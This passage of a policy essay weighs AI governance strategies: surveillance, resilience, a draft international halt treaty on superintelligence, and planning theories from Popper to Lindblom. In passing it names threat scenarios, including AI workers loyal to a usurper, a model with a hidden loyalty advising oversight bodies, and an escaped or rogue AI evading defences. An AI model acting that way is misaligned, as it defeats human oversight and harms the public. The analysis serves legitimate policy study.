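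Anyone who later took over the government could switch on the Panopticon. Bostrom acknowledges this danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", and adds that if a world government fell into the wrong hands, no other country would remain as an example of a better way. The Panopticon would already include the kind of loyal AI workers described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, since AI would do most of the watching and people would have few chances to refuse. Bostrom replies that a careful system started in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis, but he reaches no overall verdict.

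Bostrom also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and warned that extreme cases lead to bad laws. The lack of such data is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a sudden discovery would not show up in a trend beforehand. But a government would need some evidence before watching everyone. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI did little to help novices make a virus, suggests that biology had not yet reached the point Bostrom fears.

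### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue for putting most of the effort into surviving and limiting harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, recognises the same dilemma as the grid: a defence against one kind of AI danger may worsen another. It divides measures for resilience into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be:

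- protecting institutions such as the free press;
- building up expertise, transparency and international cooperation;
- early warning systems, defences against known risks, and protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining group includes open models, competition between AI companies and competition between regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these could make it harder to control an AI far beyond human ability. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

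Critics object to restriction because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and because restriction creates single points of failure. If many services rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. In the 2000s, for instance, worms could spread through huge numbers of computers because so many ran Windows. A defence that depends on keeping models secret can also fail suddenly if somebody steals one or finds a cheaper way to train it.

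In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions delay the wide availability of similar models by at most a few months. To keep the restrictions effective, a government would have to control open models, then customers' access to commercial ones, and perhaps the publication of research. Each new technology could then become a reason to extend those powers. History offers some reassurance, since the United States eventually rolled back its export controls on encryption software. But it did so partly because of court rulings, and someone seizing power would try to control the courts.

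They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, companies and hospitals, whereas a president can often restrict companies with an order. That speed is useful in an emergency, but a power that one person can use quickly is also easier to abuse.

People who worry about catastrophe had made a similar case before. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged societies to adapt as well. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner proposes using "adaptation buffers". A buffer is the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability, as explained in *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive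 Revolution. The purpose of restrictions would then be only to protect people while they prepare.

The buffer between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and its spread has to be longer than the time it takes to build defences. If the capability spreads after nine months and a vaccine programme takes five years, a government that starts the programme at the demonstration will finish more than four years late. It would have to start slow defences like this well before the demonstration.

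### What resilience cannot repair

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects accidents to become normal as companies connect AI to systems that are already complicated. A country that handles them well could gain more from AI than the country that developed it first. The argument uses intermediate scenarios, in which each incident may cost billions of dollars but falls well below a national catastrophe, so it gives little guidance on losses from which a country never recovers.

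People could not recover from extinction. A successful usurper might also dismantle the courts, press and elections that people would need to recover, and AI soldiers would not change sides later. Restrictions might be justified despite their drawbacks if they were the only way to prevent such a loss. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their version of resilience includes making harm less likely after a shock, as well as recovering from it. This is a good answer for a stolen model, because repaired software may stop the thief, but it is less convincing for an AI or a dictator able to get past every defence.

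They are also confident partly because they expect organisations to notice bad behaviour early. They argue that a robot willing to steal paperclips for its owner would lose its job long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But early warnings help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI failed to act on the warnings it had before the Hugging Face attack.

### Choosing between conflicting safeguards

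The water planners' rules can compare policies once someone assigns a loss to each outcome, but people disagree deeply about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be. A planner could start by prioritising irreversible losses. A biological attack that kills 100,000 people is terrible, but the survivors can strengthen their defences. On this view, a government should accept some extra risk of such an attack to avoid a much larger risk of permanent dictatorship.

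Irreversibility is a less helpful guide when a safeguard exchanges one permanent loss for another. Suppose universal surveillance would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 0.5% but raise the chance of permanent dictatorship from 1% to 3%. Extinction risk would fall by 1.5 percentage points and dictatorship risk would rise by 2, so surveillance would be worthwhile only if dictatorship were less than three-quarters as bad as extinction. Evidence cannot settle that comparison, and it may not settle the percentages either. Officials can also call almost any danger irreversible to justify the powers they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests testing such claims by asking officials to explain why the usual ways of correcting mistakes would fail.

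Planners can also build checks into a safeguard. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, and so that each official sees only the information they need. Such checks can cause delay. Suppose five bodies must approve a shutdown order, and each has an independent 90% chance of answering in time. The chance that all five answer in time is 59%. If any three are enough, the chance rises to 99%, and a usurper would still have to control three bodies to misuse the order. But the check offers no protection if the president appoints three of the five. It could also fail if all five take advice from the same AI model and that model has a hidden loyalty.

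An expiry date forces a government to justify a power again, but the power can still become permanent. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, by Samuel Martin, describes a scenario in which this happens to temporary surveillance against dangerous AI. Something similar happened with the Patriot Act. After September 11, 2001, the US Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times, and they lapsed in 2020.

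A fixed end date for a safeguard can come too early, for example if limits on AI models' help with biology end before rapid vaccines are ready. The government could instead end the limits when the vaccines are ready, but then officials who like the power the limits give them would have a reason to let the vaccine programme run late. Somebody who gains nothing from the limits should therefore judge when the vaccines are ready.

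## Planning toward a chosen end state

Most of the planners discussed so far began with a catastrophe and looked for ways to interrupt it. Others choose an outcome first, as Robinson did for energy, and work back to what would have to be in place. In AI policy, the most detailed plan of this kind is for an internationally verified halt to the development of *superintelligence*, AI that is much better than people at every intellectual task. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built any time soon would probably lead to human extinction.

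### Four scenarios and one preferred end

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
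| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer the halt, but the comparison makes it look better than it should. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, yet they seem to have rated a halt that countries have already put in place. A halt that several countries ignored would probably score worse on loss of control and war.

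Their case against the US National Project is supported by *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong motive to attack before anyone gets it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 4 if it races whatever the other does, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do so. Inspections that raise its confidence from 30% to 50% would therefore lead it to hold back instead of racing.

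Barnett and Scher accept that governments are not ready to halt AI development, so they ask governments to preserve the option. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping dangerous AI projects worldwide. It would have to handle an emergency, then a pause of months or years, then a moratorium that might last decades. Working backwards from the moratorium shows that governments must be able to find AI chips, tell what people are using them for, and agree on who can order a stop. All of this must be in place before dangerous models spread too widely for any order to work.

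### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn the preferred end state into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Its main terms are:

- A ban on training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitoring of training runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered it.
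- Monitored facilities for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- A ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- "Protective Actions" as a last resort, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, including in countries that never signed.

Countries could lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in aligning AI with human goals and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

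The plan depends on four conditions. The United States and China must both take part, because Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other countries must join or be unable to compete, since the next closest developer might take only a couple of years longer. Advanced AI must still require thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find. Leaders must also want a halt, which they did not in 2025.

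The treaty mainly controls training, so it works best if countries stop before anyone has trained a model that can largely automate AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up AI research, so an agreement negotiated now might well need that monitoring.

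Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should now find out where AI chips are, develop chips that can report their location and use, set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, avoid building secret data centres, and train people in verification. They also describe a hypothetical path that starts with joint declarations and shared information, moves to annual confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only then sets binding limits.

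### Theories of victory and viatopia

In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis argue that everyone working on AI policy should state the outcome they are working toward. They define a *theory of victory* as an endgame combined with a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, the risk of an AI catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins humanity's future must be negligible for a very long time, and people must still be free to choose what comes next. The strategy must be plausible and guide action, which rules out hoping for a lucky technical barrier.

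The standard for the endgame is demanding because small risks add up. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe comes to about 63% over a century. Convergence Analysis therefore wants the risk to keep falling rather than settle at a low level, but accepts that a less durable arrangement might give people time to build a better one. It suggests an expected time to failure of at least several hundred years. Even if that time were 1,000 years, a constant risk would mean a nearly 10% chance of failure per century.

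Katzke and Bullock discuss three candidate end states. A moratorium keeps AI below a threshold by international agreement. An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency using AI, with the power to enforce safety. Defensive acceleration is an effort to keep defensive technology ahead of offensive technology. Katzke and Bullock don't choose between these, and they advise others who are undecided to prefer measures that serve several of them, such as strengthening the organisations that govern AI.

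Katzke and Bullock compare the problem with the one physicists faced in 1945. Einstein wanted a world government, and Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to force other countries to disarm. The world got mutual deterrence instead, which does not meet Katzke and Bullock's standard because it relies on leaders staying rational. The history supports their view that the endgame deserves early thought, but it also shows that a clear endgame may have little influence on what governments do, even when famous people argue for it.

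In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a less specific destination, *viatopia*. This is an intermediate state of society from which people are on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. Viatopia might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and ways for people to reflect on their values and change course.

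MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of a worthless future has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. The formal definition therefore permits a large risk of disaster, although MacAskill's informal list does not. A planner worried about extinction would have to add a separate limit on that risk.

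### Popper's case against blueprints

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked "utopian engineering", meaning plans to remodel a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred *piecemeal engineering*, in which governments tackle the most urgent evils one institution at a time and learn from their mistakes. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, sets out Popper's reasons. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planners need great power over them. The work also outlasts the leaders who began it, and their successors may want something else. Above all, nobody knows enough about society to predict the results. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he expected the planners to end up improvising, which he called "unplanned planning".

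A halt would leave most of society alone, but it has some of the features Popper feared. It would need worldwide powers to inspect computers and restrict research, and it would have to survive many changes of government. If each four-year US administration has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the chance that the United States stays in the halt for seven terms is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

Alexander replies that Popper offers a false choice between fixing single problems and rebuilding everything. Some problems are so intertwined that solving one makes another worse, and a government can address them together without planning every detail of society. Alexander's examples are the New Deal and the reforms of Britain's post-war Labour government. MacAskill adds that during a transition to superintelligence many huge problems would arrive at once, and somebody would have to decide which matter most. These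 replies justify having a direction, but they don't show that anyone knows enough to run a decades-long halt.

### Small steps, and where they stop

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a more practical case for small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom argued that officials cannot list all their values and compare every possible policy. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and correct it later. People with different values can often agree on the next measure even if they disagree about its purpose. Lindblom later pointed out that many small changes in quick succession can transform a society faster than a rare large one.

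Taking small steps works only if people survive their mistakes and have time to correct them. MacAskill thinks the transition to superintelligence may happen too fast for this, and no one could correct a mistake that caused extinction.

A series of small improvements can also end at a policy that no single further step would improve. Alexander pictures policies as points in a mountain range, where height stands for how well society does. Someone who only walks uphill will stop at the nearest peak, even if a much higher one lies across a valley. Suppose a country's present AI policy is worth 5, each neighbouring policy is worth 4, and a policy two steps away is worth 12. A government that accepts only immediate improvements will keep its present policy. To reach the policy worth 12, it has to know that policy exists and accept a temporary drop to 4.

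The danger is that it accepts the loss from the first step but never takes the second. It would then be left at 4, having given up something that worked for a plan it could not finish.

### When one condition is missing

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimum, the best outcome it can reach generally requires departing from the other conditions too. Meeting more of the conditions can therefore make things worse. For example, a polluting monopoly may charge high prices and produce too little, which also limits its pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly without taxing the pollution, output and pollution both rise.

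The halt could fail in a similar way. Scher and colleagues say that limits on training and research have to go together, because better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer operations. They use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, 100 times the treaty's limit. At that pace, training it would fit under the limit in about 4.2 years.

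If governments limit training but not research, companies may put more effort into efficiency. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the dangerous model would fit under the limit in about 2.6 years. It would then need fewer chips, so more people could train it and inspectors would find it harder to catch them. The training limit might still be worth having for the delay, but it would also have helped to undermine its own enforcement.

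The theorem shows only that a partly completed plan can do harm. Planners can check each partial outcome, and a plan with four steps has only 14, excluding complete success and complete failure. Checking them is better than abandoning the end state, which would be a mistake if most of the partial outcomes are improvements.

### Whose end state, and can people leave it?

People who disagree about values will want different endgames. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about AI's future, by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI does now. MIRI puts human survival first. Andreessen wants technology to grow as fast as possible and regards stagnation and regulation as the enemy. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and the freedom to refuse systems that harm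 them. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that treating any one future as inevitable narrows the policies governments will consider.

In one reply, which follows Lindblom, Barnett and Scher expect people who doubt that AI will escape human control to support an off switch anyway, because it would also help against terrorists. MacAskill proposes aiming for things that are useful whatever people want, such as the ability to avoid war. Either approach may produce agreement on the first steps, but a society must eventually decide how much growth to give up for safety, and a list of generally useful things doesn't settle that.

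A chosen end state may also be hard to leave. Under the draft treaty, amendments need consensus on the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an amendment to end the halt, even if the other thought ending it was safe. A withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and would still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

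Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse. If a company built superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Waiting is also easier to reverse, since people can build superintelligence after a halt but may be unable to undo it once it exists. I find this the strongest argument for the halt, provided that the inspection system does not help someone take power. Viatopia has a milder version of this problem. MacAskill wants its institutions to keep many futures open but also to be hard to overturn, and a later generation might want to change those institutions.

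### What each step is worth by itself

Suppose a plan has four steps that cost 1 each, and each step has an independent 70% chance of success. The end state is worth 10, but only if all four steps succeed. The chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the expected benefit is 2.4, less than the total cost of 4.

If each successful step is worth 1.5 by itself, that adds 4 × 0.7 × 1.5, or 4.2, to the plan's expected value and makes the plan worthwhile. It would break even at about 0.6 per successful step. Taking the steps in order and stopping at the first failure also helps, because the planner often avoids spending resources on later steps.

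| Version of the plan | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps at once, with value only at the end | 2.4 | 4 | −1.6 |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first failure | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| All four at once, with each success worth 1.5 by itself | 6.6 | 4 | +2.6 |

The second version takes longer, which may be impossible if AI is advancing quickly.

The steps may also be linked. Scher and colleagues expect political will once leaders understand the danger, and leaders alarmed enough to accept inspections might accept the other measures too. If all four steps always succeed or fail together, the chance of reaching the end state is 70%, and the plan gains 7 and gives up 4 even if no step has any value by itself. People who disagree about the halt may therefore disagree about whether one frightening event would make all the steps succeed together. Since nobody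 can be sure of that, planners should ask what each step is worth if the end state never comes.

| Step toward a halt | Value if there is never a halt | Possible harm without the other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Record where advanced AI chips are | Helps officials find smuggled chips, or the servers an escaped model is using | Tells someone seizing power which data centres to take |
| Run a hotline between American and Chinese AI officials | Could stop one country from mistaking a rogue AI's attack for the other's, as RAND's players feared | Little, unless officials rely on it too much |
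| Ban research on more efficient AI training | Might slow dangerous AI for a while | Researchers may move to less careful countries, and useful science stops |

The hotline is cheap and useful in almost any future, so governments should have one whether or not they want a halt. The chip record is also worthwhile if the law limits who can use it and for what. The research ban is valuable mainly as part of the whole plan and could do harm on its own, so it should wait until the main AI powers are ready to adopt it together. Scher and colleagues propose a staged path in roughly this order, with research restrictions introduced alongside the other binding limits.

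Officials could still draft the ban's definitions and test ways of verifying it now, to shorten the lead time.

### The ozone treaty

Barnett and Scher cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a precedent. Countries agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol's preamble named eliminating ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective, but its first schedule only required countries to halve CFC use by the late 1990s. As the evidence of damage grew and companies developed substitutes, governments tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

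The protocol made such revisions easier by requiring scientific reviews at least every four years. The parties could also tighten limits on chemicals already covered without waiting for every country to ratify a new agreement. The draft AI treaty similarly calls for a review conference every three years and would let a technical body change the training thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. Such provisions answer part of Popper's objection, since planners can keep a fixed goal and still learn from experience.

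But each cut in CFCs reduced the damage to the ozone layer, and would have done so even if half the world's countries had kept using them. A halt to superintelligence development is different because any country that kept going could still build it, which Scher and colleagues say must not happen "even once". The ozone plan is therefore like the version of the example in which every step is useful, while the halt is closer to the version in which nearly all the value comes at the end.

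Verification was also easier for ozone. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the violation by sampling air far from any factory, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Inspectors would have to rely on chip sales, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that past bans mostly covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, and AI's short-term benefits are likely to be large.

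### What "avoid" can hide

Planning to avoid a catastrophe seems to escape many of these objections. Popper himself wanted governments to state their aims negatively, because people agree more easily about which miseries to remove than about what would make everyone happy. A plan to prevent a ten-day blackout fits this advice well, since life continues much as before if the plan works.

Extinction caused by superintelligence fits Popper's argument less well. He trusted agreement about misery because people know it from experience, and he distrusted plans for happiness because new forms of it were "theoretical, unreal things". Nobody has experienced superintelligence, so opinions about its dangers are theoretical too. Popper's reason for expecting people to agree therefore does not apply to these dangers, though they may still be real.

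A plan to "avoid" catastrophe can also include goals that people would not otherwise accept. Convergence Analysis reasonably counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, but planners then have to decide what makes a society dystopian, and Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute would give very different answers. Scher and colleagues' path ends with the safe introduction of superintelligence, so someone who never wants superintelligence could support the halt for decades without realizing that the plan leads there.

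Choosing how to avoid a catastrophe also means choosing a future. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, and a person whose illness a more advanced AI might have cured would be among those who lose out. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% may find that loss clearly justified, while someone who puts it at one in a million may not. Planners who propose to avoid a catastrophe should therefore describe the world that would exist if their plan succeeded, including who would hold the new powers and what people would have to do without. If many people who fear the catastrophe would still reject that world, they disagree with the planners about the end state, even though the plan mentions only a danger.
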